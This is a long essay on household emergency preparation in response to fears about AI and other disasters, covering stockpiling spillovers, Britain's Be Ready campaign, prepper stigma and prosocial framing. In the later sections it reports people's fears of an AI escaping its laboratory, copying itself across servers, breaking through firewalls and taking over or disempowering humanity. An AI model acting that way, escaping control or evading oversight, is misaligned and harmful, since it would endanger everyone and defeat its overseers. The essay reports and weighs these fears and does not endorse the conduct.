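The nearest comparison for the heads of AI companies is with the leaders who controlled nuclear weapons, all of whom had bunkers. The US government dug one for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, and in December 1961 the Navy built one for Kennedy on an island near his family's house in Florida. In October 1962 Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following summer they set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Their shelters had not stopped them from being afraid, and fear probably made them more careful. But agreement was also easier because each had a single rival to bargain with and tests in the atmosphere are hard to hide.

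## How one household's preparation affects neighbours and public services

A leader's bunker matters mostly for its effect on the leader's decisions. An ordinary family's stored supplies won't affect whether a war starts or an AI escapes control, but they can affect who on the street gets water when the taps run dry. Defenders of personal preparation rely heavily on these spillovers, while critics point to March 2020, when stockpiling helped empty shop shelves.

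### What a full cupboard leaves for other people

Suppose an outage cuts off food and water to 1,000 households for three days, and the emergency services can supply 300 of them. Households with their own stock need no delivery. If p is the share of households that are prepared, the number going without is

1,000 × (1 − p) − 300,

or zero once p is large enough to make the result negative.

| Prepared households | Households needing help | Households going without | Chance that an unprepared household gets help |
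|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 30% |
| 130 | 870 | 570 | 34% |
| 300 | 700 | 400 | 43% |
| 500 | 500 | 200 | 60% |
| 700 | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Until 700 households are prepared, each additional one reduces the number going without by one, but much of that benefit goes to the household itself. When nobody else is prepared, a household that stores food avoids a 70% chance of going without and gives up a 30% chance of a delivery, so it keeps 0.7 of the benefit and its neighbours get 0.3. When 500 households are already prepared, the neighbours' share of the benefit from the next one rises to 0.6. In general, the neighbours' share equals the chance that the household would otherwise have received a delivery.

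This makes the defenders' argument good for moderate disasters but poor for extreme ones. If help reached only 10 households in 1,000 after a devastating cyberattack, 99% of the benefit of a stocked cupboard would go to its owner. After a small outage with enough help for everyone, the cupboard frees a delivery that nobody else needs. A household with three days' food will also still need help on the fourth day, though the delay is useful if lorries from elsewhere have arrived by then.

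Who gets the deliveries also matters. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 households include someone frail or ill. If responders deliver at random and nobody has stored supplies, about 60 of those 200 get help. If the other 800 households all have supplies, all 200 get help. But if responders know where the 200 live and go there first, they can reach all of them even when nobody has stored anything.

Britain has lists for this purpose, the Priority Services Registers, through which energy and water companies give extra support to customers who need it. Joining is free. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), 38% of 10,791 adults said that someone in their household was registered with at least one company. At that rate, the example would have 380 households on the priority list for 300 deliveries, so the list would need a further ranking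 to protect the frailest.

Researchers have hardly tested whether prepared households need less help in real emergencies. *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* compared official advice on household emergency kits in Canada, China, England, Japan and Scotland and looked for the evidence behind it. It found gaps in that evidence, including on how far the kits reduce demand on essential services, the benefit governments usually cite. *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness*, a systematic review, examined whether training and similar programmes left people with more supplies, better plans and more knowledge, but not whether those people later needed less help. Maghelal and Arlikatti, in *Disaster preparedness kits ready or not?*, a study of flash floods in the Indian state of Uttarakhand,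 call for more research to show that kits help people survive. A household with stored water very likely needs less help than one without, but nobody seems to know how much less.

### Infections avoided and supplies shared

Protection against disease can help other people more than stored food can. A prepared household frees at most one delivery in the outage, but a person who avoids infection in an epidemic also avoids starting a chain of further cases. If each case leads to 1.5 others, avoiding one infection early on prevents about seven more over the next three rounds (1.5 + 2.25 + 3.4).

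That figure is too high if the epidemic eventually reaches nearly everyone, because many of the seven would then catch the disease from somebody else. Delaying those infections can still save lives if it keeps hospitals from filling up or lasts until a vaccine arrives. Many reusable respirators have a valve that lets breath out unfiltered, so they protect people near an infected wearer less than masks that filter in both directions.

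Defenders also say that prepared people will have something to share. A family of four that stores two weeks of drinking water, at the British government's allowance of three litres per person per day, has 168 litres. If an outage ends after three days, the family has used 36 litres and could have given away 132, enough for 14 neighbours for those three days. But the family doesn't know on the first day how long the outage will last, so a cautious one will keep its water. People can share more easily when they know roughly how long a disruption will last, so a reliable radio bulletin may lead them to give away more water than an appeal to generosity would.

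Skills are easier to share because they aren't used up. In the Cabinet Office survey, 48% of people felt confident that they could perform first aid, and 17% had completed a course in the previous year. Goodwill also seems fairly common. In the same survey, 71% said they would volunteer to help their neighbourhood recover if it was safe, and 41% said they had given a neighbour extra support in an earlier emergency, including the COVID-19 pandemic. The headline results don't show whether prepared people helped more often than others, so they can't confirm Brooks's hope that prepared people would guide others through a crisis.

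### Why the date of purchase matters

Suppose a shop sells 100 packs of pasta a week, starts each week with 150 in stock, and can get ten extra packs a week from its supplier. If 200 local households each buy one extra pack, spread evenly over 20 weeks, sales rise to 110 a week, which the shop can supply. If all 200 try to buy their extra pack in the same week, customers want 300 packs and half of those requests go unmet. Households that bought early also don't need to join a later rush, which leaves more for people who couldn't afford to stock up beforehand.

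This is close to what happened in Britain in 2020. The Irish Examiner's *UK supermarkets see coronavirus-driven sales surge* reports findings from the market research company Kantar that shoppers made 15 million more supermarket trips in the week to 17 March than in the same week a month earlier, and that average spending rose by 16%. Only 3% of people buying dry pasta and 6% of those buying liquid soap took home extraordinary quantities. Kantar's Fraser McKevitt blamed the shortages on people who added a few items and shopped more often, and who wouldn't have considered this stockpiling. He added that people were also eating at home more.

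So a person can contribute to a shortage without being greedy, and probably without knowing it. People who couldn't go from shop to shop lost the most. The government had advised people to have food delivered where possible, but only 14.6% of households received an online delivery over four weeks, which McKevitt thought was well below demand (dtoday's *Britische Supermärkte verzeichnen Rekordumsätze in Corona-Krise*). Masks created a more direct conflict. At the end of February 2020, the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying them because health workers could not get enough. Someone who had bought a respirator in 2018 did not reduce the supply for health workers in 2020, and may have helped keep a manufacturer in business.

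The British government's Be Ready campaign provided a calmer test in October 2026, when it asked households to keep three days of supplies. Over the next ten days, sales of bottled water were 67% higher than a year earlier, and those of tinned and jarred goods were 37% higher. *UK Bottled Water Sales Rose 67% After 'Be Ready' Campaign Launch* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that about 400,000 more people a day bought tinned meat, but the typical pack stayed at around 500 grams. In *Demand for canned food soars in UK after government stockpiling campaign*, Williams quotes McKevitt, by then at the research firm Worldpanel, as saying that the growth again came from more people adding items and not from "shoppers piling their trolleys high".

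McKevitt described first a crisis and then a success in almost identical terms. The main difference was that in 2026 nobody urgently needed the goods and suppliers had time to catch up. Even so, the online grocer Ocado ran out of several kinds of bottled water, batteries and baked beans within days, according to LBC's *Baked beans, water and batteries fly off supermarket shelves* (2026), and the electronics chain Maplin sold all its wind-up radios. The government had advised people to add items gradually, but a national launch on a single day sent many of them to the shops at once.

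People who expect the singularity face the same problem, since they tend to follow the same news and could all panic at the same AI incident. If they intend to buy masks and water, they help their neighbours by doing so when no such incident is in the news. Buying early also benefits the buyer, which is why Norman recommends it for respirators.

### Supplies or neighbours

Some disaster researchers think that social ties save more lives than stored supplies. The best-known evidence comes from the tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 and killed nearly 20,000 people. Daniel Aldrich and Yasuyuki Sawada (2015) compared 133 municipalities, where death rates ranged from zero to about a tenth of the residents. Higher waves killed more people, but after adjusting for the waves and other local conditions, the researchers found lower death rates in places with more social capital,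 meaning trust and ties among residents. A likely reason is that neighbours knocked on doors and helped older people to higher ground. Nakahara and Ichikawa (2013), in *Mortality in the 2011 Tsunami in Japan*, found that death rates tended to rise with age, so such help could have made a large difference.

*Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* followed 860 people aged 65 and over who lived in the path of the tsunami and had joined a health study seven months earlier. The tsunami killed 33 of them, although it arrived an hour after the earthquake. Better-connected people were more likely to die that day, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another 95 people died over the next 38 months, when those with frequent social contact died at a little under half the rate of the others.

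Both findings can be true. Aldrich and Sawada compared towns, and in a close-knit town neighbours may check on even a loner. The people who check on others could be taking the greatest risk, which would explain why ties protected the town but not the best-connected individuals. With only 33 deaths, though, the result for the day itself could easily be chance. The later result is more reliable, but healthier people find it easier to see friends, so contact may not have caused all of the difference.

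Social ties also mattered after the 1995 Kobe earthquake. By a common estimate, neighbours and relatives pulled out about three-quarters of the people rescued from collapsed buildings, because they were there before professional rescuers arrived.

None of this research directly compares social ties with stored supplies, and which helps more must depend on the disaster. Stored food is useless against a tsunami, and in the first hour after an earthquake a neighbour with a car jack is more useful than a full pantry. But in a two-week outage, neighbours who are good friends but have no water will be in trouble by the second day. In an epidemic, frequent visits can spread the disease, though somebody still has to leave shopping at the door of those who are ill.

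Personal preparation could also harm neighbours in ways that would not show up in shopping data. Some people keep their stores secret so that nobody will come asking, and others plan to leave at the first sign of trouble. A family that leaves reduces the demand for deliveries, as does a prepared family that stays. But if the family that leaves includes the street's only nurse, or the one person who knows which flat a deaf neighbour lives in, the neighbours may be worse off than if it had stayed without any supplies. In the Cabinet Office survey, 48% of people thought they had a neighbour who might need extra support in an emergency, while only 17% belonged to a neighbourhood messaging group.

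There is little evidence on whether preparing makes people withdraw. The systematic review of preparedness programmes found that none had used validated measures to check for side effects such as household conflict or stigma. Brooks's advice to build networks for mutual help encourages contact with others, and swapping telephone numbers with next-door neighbours takes about ten minutes.

### Britain's Be Ready campaign

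Governments have argued more often than preppers that preparation helps neighbours. Britain's Resilience Action Plan of 2025 says that the government "cannot do it alone" and suggests that for the average person resilience may mean looking out for vulnerable neighbours. Earlier, in May 2024, *Oliver Dowden to tell Brits to stockpile* (Ward, 2024) reported that the Deputy Prime Minister would urge every household to be able to manage for 72 hours.

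Be Ready is a three-year campaign to get people to follow that advice, and it began on 22 October 2026. The checklist includes nine litres of drinking water per person, food that needs no cooking, a torch, a battery-powered or wind-up radio, medicines and cash. More than 500 charities, businesses, religious groups and other organisations joined the campaign (Outlook India). Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, said that no specific threat had prompted the advice and that people should be "alert but not alarmed". Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, gave a prosocial reason for preparing, which was that prepared households would let the emergency services focus on people who needed more support (Eastern Eye).

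To support the campaign, the government said that only 13% of people felt prepared. In the Cabinet Office survey behind that figure, 13% called their household largely or totally prepared for an emergency. The publicity left out the further 33% who felt moderately prepared.

The evidence on what people own is more confusing. In a power cut that also stopped their gas and water, 25% thought they could manage for a day or less before needing supplies or help. In the example of 1,000 households, 250 would need help by the second day, and 300 deliveries would cover them all. But when people were asked how many litres of bottled water they had, only 4% had three days' worth for their household. By that measure, 960 households would need help and 660 would go without. The true number probably lies between these estimates, because people overestimate their supplies but can also drink juice, or fill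 a few pans if they have some warning. The campaign's benefit to the emergency services could be anything from very large to almost nothing, depending on which answer is more accurate.

### Who can afford it, and who ought to pay

Verdant, a think tank, priced the food and water on the checklist at £12 per adult for the bare minimum and nearly £20 at typical prices. It estimated that 3.1 million households, roughly one in nine, had neither the income nor the savings to buy them, according to London Loves Business' *'Bordering on irresponsible' as government accused of abandoning millions*. These households contain 6.4 million people. In the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's survey of low-income families, *Record numbers cannot afford the essentials* (2026), 47% had gone hungry, cut down their meals or skipped them in the previous 30 days for lack of money. Helen Barnard of the food bank charity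 Trussell told LBC, in *‘Already living through an emergency’*, that such families had "no margin" for emergency supplies.

Price is not the only thing that makes it hard for some households to store extra supplies. Xataka's *Un insulto a 14 millones de hogares* describes Samantha Richards, a single mother who works full-time. She would have to buy the supplies with money meant for her son's care during the school holidays. Her son is autistic and needs certain foods that must be refrigerated.

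The government can answer part of this with the arithmetic above. If one household in nine can't afford supplies, about 110 of the 1,000 will need help, and there is enough for 300. So if richer households do stock up, they leave more help for poorer ones, provided it reaches them. A government spokesperson made much the same point to LBC, adding that many useful steps, such as joining a priority register, cost nothing.

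That reply justifies asking people who can afford it to prepare, but it doesn't justify leaving the rest to hope for a delivery. Verdant put the cost of a one-off payment to the 3.1 million households at £70 million, or about £23 each, which is roughly the price of the cheapest version of the kit for two adults. London Loves Business' *'Not everyone can afford three days of food'* reports that more than 180 experts, farmers and community food leaders asked instead for national, regional and local food stores. Whoever runs shared stores can send food to where the outage is, while most private stock sits in places that still have power. But private stock is already in the house when the roads are blocked.

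The public seems to see both government and individuals as responsible for emergency preparation. In the Cabinet Office survey, 82% wanted the UK government to take all or much of the responsibility for preparing their area for an emergency. Only 31% said the same of themselves, but another 34% accepted a moderate amount. When YouGov asked more than 1,000 parents who should be *most* responsible for preparing the country for food or water shortages, 65% chose the government and 28% chose individuals or families (LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds*).

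The objection is stronger when the danger comes from a product that somebody sells than when it comes from a storm. On 2 December 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told BBC radio that he had two bank accounts and that other people might consider opening a second one for resilience. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with AI tools, had just cut off some online benefit and pension services. ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* also quotes Narayan as saying that each of us has to take "a degree of responsibility". The day before, he had said he was worried that AI could lead to human extinction, against which a second account offers no protection.

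Downing Street called the suggestion his personal view. The next day the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, said that it "isn't official government advice" and that families should decide what suited them (LBC's *'It isn't official government advice'*). Critics pointed out that a second overdraft could be risky for people who are often overdrawn. Neena Sharma, a cybersecurity specialist at Filigran, found it funny that, after trillions bet on AI and billions spent on security, citizens were told they need a spare account or some cash.

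Narayan's advice was reasonable. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, had suggested much the same in October, and 47% of adults already had more than one account. A spare account takes nothing from the neighbours and may keep its owner from borrowing from them. But it works only under certain conditions. IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026) passes on advice to choose a bank with a separate licence (because related brands can share systems), use a different card network, and keep some money in the account. People with no money to put in it gain very little. The remark sounded wrong because it came from the minister responsible for AI, who has more influence over the source of the danger than his listeners do.

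On 21 November the New York Times published a column by Ron Lieber about how his family in Brooklyn would get through a week without working infrastructure. Friends and relatives emailed it to John Palfrey, who heads the MacArthur Foundation and teaches at Harvard Law School. In *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?*, Palfrey (2026) replied that most people had never asked for this situation, and that many of the warnings came from inside the firms building the technology. He called for publicly supported limits on what those firms may do, commitments from more than one country, and civil and criminal liability for people who release a technology they have reason to know could be harmful. He also thanked Lieber for the new battery pack charging in his dining room.

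Palfrey's battery doesn't conflict with his call for regulation, since it took him very little time and he is still making that call. The two also cover different disasters. A battery helps in a blackout that the law has failed to prevent, and liability could make companies pay for some of the damage if a court can establish whose system the attackers used. Neither would help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to use a battery or sue, so Palfrey's limits would have to take effect beforehand to address that danger.

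Even if AI companies were held liable, they could fairly be asked to pay for only part of households' emergency supplies, because people need the same food and water for floods and storms. The Be Ready supplies would cost about £1.1 billion in total, at £20 for each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, also read Lieber's column. In *AI 'prepping' for the medium term*, Madhavapeddy (2026) asks what people should collectively do now, before anything breaks, but mostly recommends things a reader can do alone, such as choosing a better email provider and following the news through a feed reader. Personal advice is much easier to write because readers can act on it right away without persuading anyone else.

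## How other people receive preparation, and what prosocial wording changes

People judge neighbours who stockpile, whether or not they will need a share of the supplies. A cellar full of rice can look prudent, selfish or slightly mad. If the stockpiler also warns others about AI, that judgement can affect whether anyone listens.

### Preparation as evidence of belief

*Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, a LessWrong post, argues that there is a decent chance misaligned AI will cause an apocalypse within 20 years or so, and that people don't take this very seriously. It suggests they often assume that anyone who really believed it would live differently. The post describes war, unrest and broken supply chains as more likely than the death of everyone, so learning to manage without shops or electricity would be prudent. Doing so would also be "an honest signal to others" that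 the fear is real.

Economists and biologists call a signal honest when faking it would harm the faker more than it helped. How far a signal should change your mind depends on how much more often sincere people send it than insincere people do. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a friend means what they say about AI. If 60% of people who mean it keep two weeks of food, and 40% of people who don't mean it keep the same amount because of floods or habit, seeing the friend's supply should raise your estimate only to 60%. If 2% of sincere people build a sealed shelter and 0.1% of the others do, seeing one should raise it to 95%. These percentages are invented, but in general preparation is more convincing when it is harder to justify on other grounds. A mask and two weeks of water are good value but weak evidence of sincerity, and a campaign like Be Ready makes them weaker evidence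 by giving everybody a reason to own them.

A lack of preparation is not much of a clue either. A commenter on the post thought that AI would probably turn out to be either not that dangerous or lethal whatever people did, and that a slower collapse would leave plenty of time to get ready. Somebody with that view could be terrified and still not stockpile food. The commenter added that the best preparation, in principle, would be to invest in AI, grow rich before the disaster and buy supplies then, but refused to do this because it would increase the risk of extinction, and called it massively immoral. Giving up those profits is probably a costlier sign of sincerity than stocking a pantry, but other people can't see it.

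Savings are just as hard to interpret, because the same belief can lead some people to save and others to spend. Todd advises people to save more if they expect AGI, in case wages collapse. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) reproduces in Chinese a Business Insider article by Rob Price about AI workers who have stopped saving for retirement because they don't expect an ordinary old age. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has less money each year than the year before. The Chinese introduction adds a story about young researchers in Silicon Valley who have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer.

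Listeners respond to what advocates do, at least in other fields. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns in which local volunteers encouraged residents to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the campaign themselves recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. The study did not assign volunteers at random, but follow-up survey experiments had similar results and suggested that people took the volunteer's own panels as a sign that the volunteer believed in them. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) found that Americans who read that a climate researcher used a lot of energy at home thought the researcher less credible and were less willing to follow the researcher's advice on saving energy.

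In both studies, though, the advocates were asking other people to do what they themselves had or hadn't done. Someone who stores water and asks for regulation is asking for something different from what they did. Storing water shows that they expect trouble, but not that they think regulation would prevent it. A closer equivalent to installing a solar panel is giving something up for the sake of prevention, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from the AI industry before issuing a public warning.

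A doubtful listener also needs to know more than whether a speaker is sincere, because sincere people can be wrong. Suppose you think a warning has a 10% chance of being right if the speaker means it and 5% if not. If you go from 50% to 95% sure that the speaker is sincere, the warning's chance of being right rises only from 7.5% to just under 10%. By November 2026, few people who followed the subject can have doubted that its best-known pessimists were frightened. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo describes himself as "scared, sad, and angry". Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, said that the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". METR had just reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but Anthropic had redacted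 the most important data. Publishing those data would do more to persuade a sceptic than further examples of personal preparation would.

### What the word "prepper" does to a warning

The LessWrong post also describes how the plan could backfire. Preppers have a reputation as conspiracy theorists with "wonky ideas". People who worry about AI already hold an idea that sounds odd to outsiders, and they don't want to be grouped with people nobody takes seriously. The post suggests this may be partly why the forum talked so little about surviving a bad outcome.

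SurvivalBlog's *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI* is an example of the writing that people who prepare for a singularity would be associated with. The blog's founder, who claims to avoid alarmism, fears that within months an AI could escape its laboratory and copy itself unstoppably across the world's servers. The reasons given include AI systems breaking through firewalls, which many safety researchers also worry about, and "showing signs of self-awareness", a much shakier claim. A reader who first meets the argument there may dismiss the concern about firewalls along with the claim about self-awareness.

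Research on other movements suggests this worry is justified. Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) found that people tended to picture typical environmentalists and feminists as eccentric and militant, and were less willing to take up a cause or habit when the person promoting it fitted that stereotype. Nobody seems to have run the same test with preppers. The stereotype of preppers may be unfair, though an unfair stereotype can damage a speaker as much as a fair one. Michael Mills, a criminologist who interviewed 39 preppers in 18 American states, found that much of what they feared came from mainstream news and official warnings.

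Some people keep their preparations quiet. In *Wait, Wait, Don't Tell Me*, Oliver, an essayist who expects to wake one day to dead power grids or paralysed banks, plans to "quietly amass" enough food and water for her whole family, because she doesn't want them to think she is overreacting. Price's article opens with a safety researcher he calls Henry, who puts the chance that AI becomes a threat to everyone's survival within a few years at about 50%. Henry gives a third of his income to AI safety charities and has sworn off dating to concentrate on the work. He has also planned a shelter made from a pressurized plant-growing tent and stacked filters. He thought it would cost less than $10,000, including three years of food. The signalling argument implies that he should be very persuasive, but he asked Price for a pseudonym, for a reason related to "doomsday preppers", and readers can't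 judge an anonymous stranger's sincerity as well as a friend's.

Journalists who write about famous preppers often draw both conclusions at once. Dupré writes that AI has made the billionaires more paranoid and, a few paragraphs later, that many of them are backing their words with money. NDTV treats OpenAI head Sam Altman's old list of supplies as a clue to what he really expects. Ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים* repeats a Wall Street Journal finding that some of Anthropic's first employees looked into buying remote land in the United States as an escape plan in case the technology got out of control. Ynet takes this as proof that the fear is genuine. It concludes that no statement of good intentions from the company can now calm the public, and notes approvingly that European regulators do not rely on voluntary ethics.

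So the signal can work without helping the person who sends it. Ynet's readers are likely to become more worried about AI and less trusting of the people who build it. A campaigner for regulation might welcome this, but an Anthropic employee who hoped to look responsible would not.

In the guide, Norman deals with the label by setting aside a style of preparing that looks "more like an aesthetic than a calculated choice" before recommending any supplies, and then arguing for inexpensive steps with little downside. This probably reduces the stigma of following the advice, since few people think less of a neighbour for owning a mask and some bottled water. But it also removes most of the signal that preparing sends to others. Preparation attracts stigma and persuades people for largely the same reason, that ordinary people don't do it. I therefore doubt that it will often be a good way to spread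 a warning, and the better reason to get supplies is their practical use.

### Appeals to self-interest and to other people's good

The reasons preparers give may matter more than what they buy. Researchers could test this during COVID-19 because precautions against infection protect both the person who takes them and everyone else. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021) ran the most useful set of studies, reported in *Don’t get it or don’t spread it*. On 14 and 16 March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases, they showed volunteers a short text and a flier. One version described the virus as a serious threat "to you", another "to your community", and a third named both. The volunteers then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they intended to take various precautions. Most were measures such as washing hands and staying at home, but the list also included buying food reserves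 and medication.

In the first study, of 988 people, intentions averaged 76.4 among those who saw no message, 79.2 after the personal message, 81.9 after the public one and 79.8 after the combined one. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only the public message clearly raised intentions compared with no message. They then added a second study of 1,188 people, and across both studies intentions were about 2.5 points higher after the public message than after the personal one. A randomly chosen reader of the public message would have stronger intentions than a randomly chosen reader of the personal one about 55% of the time, against 50% if the wording made no difference.

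A month later the advantage had disappeared. Between 17 and 30 April, 3,985 people rated their intentions before and after reading one of the messages. All three versions raised intentions by 3 to 4 points, with negligible differences between them. Jordan and colleagues say their data can't explain the change. I suspect that by late April almost everyone already knew they might infect other people.

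The last study measured what people did when, in December 2020, a COVID-19 newsletter invited its 152,556 subscribers to install an app that warns people who have been near an infected person. Of the readers who opened the email, 6.3% clicked the link when the email mentioned only the benefit to themselves, 6.6% when it mentioned only the benefit to others, and 7.3% when it mentioned both. The newsletter's staff divided the subscribers by surname and sent the three versions on different days, so something other than the wording may have caused the differences.

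Jordan and colleagues also found that people who saw a large threat to their community intended to take more precautions, and that this link was stronger than the link with perceived threat to themselves. Among 1,522 participants who had played games for money between 2012 and 2018, those who had shared more with a stranger reported slightly stronger intentions to take precautions during the pandemic. *Compassionate goals predict COVID-19 health behaviors during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* reports a similar pattern in three American studies. People who aimed to support others took more precautions, and said they did so to protect themselves as well as friends and strangers. These are correlations, but they count against the assumption that people who take care of themselves must care less about everyone else.

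In later experiments elsewhere, the two kinds of appeal mostly worked about equally well. A Japanese replication, *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*, found no advantage for either, and people who were especially sensitive to rejection did not respond differently. In *Manipulating risk of infection and appeal to public benefit increase compliance*, volunteers imagined a pandemic, and an appeal to the public benefit made them more willing to follow the rules. A higher risk of infection also made them slightly more willing.

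Wording may matter more for people who don't feel threatened. *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior* reports that prosocial messages worked better than self-interested ones among people who had little fear of the virus and felt less control over what happened to them. It suggests this is because prosocial messages create a sense of joint responsibility. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely to affect them has no use for advice on avoiding it, but may still accept that others are at risk.

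Adam Grant and David Hofmann found something similar in an American hospital in 2011. Doctors and nurses tend to overrate their own immunity, so the researchers tested two signs beside the soap and gel dispensers. The signs differed by one word, saying that hand hygiene prevents either *you* or *patients* from catching diseases. Staff used about a third more soap and gel where the sign mentioned patients, while the "you" sign made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, observers secretly recorded how often staff washed their hands when they should. The sign about patients raised the rate by about a tenth, from a little over 80%.

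That is a larger effect than anything in the COVID-19 surveys, and it concerns real behaviour. It also comes from a setting where protecting other people is the job and everyone understands how a dirty hand could kill a patient. Where the public doesn't understand the mechanism, explaining it can help. In a study of 2,107 people in seven countries, Cornelia Betsch and colleagues (2017) told some participants how vaccination protects the unvaccinated by leaving a disease too few people to infect. The explanation made people more willing to get vaccinated, mainly in Western countries, where willingness had been lower. It could have had the opposite effect, because it also shows people that they can rely on others' vaccinations. An earlier experiment by Betsch's group found that appealing to the good of others worked when getting vaccinated took little effort.

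Comparable experiments on disaster supplies are hard to find. The closest evidence is the food item in Jordan and colleagues' list of precautions, and they found no clear sign that their messages worked differently on different precautions. If the messages affected all precautions alike, the flier about the community encouraged stockpiling as well as handwashing, in the same week that shoppers were emptying the shelves. People can respond to a sincere prosocial appeal in ways that leave their neighbours worse off.

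### When a good deed looks self-serving

Prosocial wording can also make people think less of the speaker. George Newman and Daylian Cain (2014) called this effect tainted altruism. In one of their experiments, people read about a man who took unpaid shifts at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Readers judged him more harshly when she worked at a homeless shelter than when she worked at a coffee shop, even though his work at the shelter also did some good. Newman and Cain argue that people judge a charitable act against a purer version with no selfish motive, but don't make that comparison for work at a coffee shop.

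The penalty shrank when readers made a different comparison. In another experiment, people thought poorly of a company that gave part of a product's profits to charity and kept the rest. Their opinion improved when the researchers reminded them that the company could have kept everything.

A household that buys a respirator and says it is for its own use is like the man in the coffee shop. If it announces that the respirator is a service to the community, it invites people to ask why it didn't give the money to a clinic. It is safest to claim a benefit to others only where one exists, and not to present that benefit as the reason for the purchase.

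People who sell survival equipment have the hardest time convincing others that their motives are prosocial. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* asks what to make of an expert who predicts an apocalypse and then offers a bunker for $39,000, the price of Ulrik Horn's ready-made shelter against mirror bacteria. It is reasonable to be suspicious of Horn's claims about how likely such a disaster is, since fear helps him sell shelters. There is less reason to suspect the filter calculations, which anyone can check. Horn has also been open about the shelters' limits and the greater importance of prevention, which someone interested only in sales would have left out.

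Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, made the boldest prosocial case for preparation in a *Scientific American* column on 27 February 2020. She urged Americans to prepare to stay at home for two or three weeks, and called this "one of the most pro-social, altruistic things you can do". Her case gave little reason to suspect self-interest, because she thought most of her readers were not in great personal danger. She argued that a household with food and medicine stored could stay out of crowded shops, avoid passing the coronavirus to someone frailer, and leave deliveries and hospital beds for people who needed them.

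Her case was strong because each step was specific and, in late February, true. Infection spreads through contact, so staying in protects others. The shelves were still full, so early buyers didn't deprive anyone. Two weeks later, the same advice would have added to the rush. Her case also didn't require readers to think well of preppers. Among AI risks, the argument applies almost unchanged to an engineered epidemic. It applies only partly to a power cut, where staying home prevents no infections and only frees a delivery for someone else, and not at all to a hostile superintelligence.

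### Why the LessWrong reader may have changed their verdict

These findings help a little in explaining the response of a reader who downvoted the *Singularity Survival Guide* and then, after one reply from Matt Brooks, said they would have upvoted it if it had been "framed like your comment". The reader may have preferred the reply's framing because it seemed to drop a claim about priority, because it added a benefit for other people, or just because its tone was different.

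Tone looks like the weakest explanation for why the reader gave way. The reply was not noticeably warmer than the post. Brooks called the downvote a bit harsh and attributed to the reader a view they had never expressed, that people shouldn't care about the most likely ways they could die. That would have annoyed many people.

The added benefit was the hope that prepared and thoughtful people would "help steer humanity through". This is a plain example of prosocial wording, which the experiments suggest has a small effect. An average shift of 2.5 points in 100 doesn't usually turn a rejection into an endorsement, but a few people may respond much more strongly than the average, and someone who objects that a post is "not prosocial" might well be one of them.

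The reader's own account suggests that priority was the main issue. They quoted the sentence about survival being a top priority as something that had contributed to the misreading. Brooks did not retract or mention that sentence, but did assure the reader that the steps were quick and cheap. If the steps take an afternoon, "top priority" can't mean that they should displace work on the shared danger, so the first objection no longer applies. I think this is the most likely explanation for the reader's change of mind, and that the benefit to others made it easier to concede gracefully. However, people are not always right about what changed their minds, and the reader wrote only a sentence or two about it.

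An experiment could separate the three by testing eight versions of the post, with or without the priority sentence, with or without the benefit to others, and in a friendly or neutral tone. Each comparison would use the whole sample, so about 1,200 readers would be enough to detect an effect the size of the one Jordan and colleagues found in March 2020.

If priority was the real issue, guide writers can address it by stating how many hours their advice will take and what it is not meant to replace. The original post needed a line like that, while praise for the social value of preppers would have been optional.

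### A letter to loved ones

On Thanksgiving, 26 November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, posted an open letter to his family on X, "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones", that combined personal and collective advice. He wrote that it was the first Thanksgiving on which he was not sure they would live to see the next. Faisal (2026) reports his odds in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*. Jurkovic thinks there is a roughly even chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 unless companies substantially and deliberately slow down. He gives a 5 to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because an AI has taken over or daily life has broken down.

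He named three main dangers: an AI that escapes control and breaks into critical infrastructure, people who use AI to build biological weapons, and leaders who hand too many decisions to machines. He also expects most of today's jobs to disappear within a decade. He asked for strict international rules to slow the AI race, and urged readers to raise the matter with their political representatives and encourage scientists, economists and philosophers to work on AI safety. For the household, he recommended about two weeks of food and water, and some cash in case online banking stops working.

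Jurkovic presented the odds as personal assessments and has acknowledged that he sees more risk than many of his peers. But Mother Jones reported that month that people who used to expect the most extreme dangers in perhaps a decade now spoke of the next few years. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine added that forecasts that short were outliers even among people who fear AI most, and many of their premises remain in dispute.

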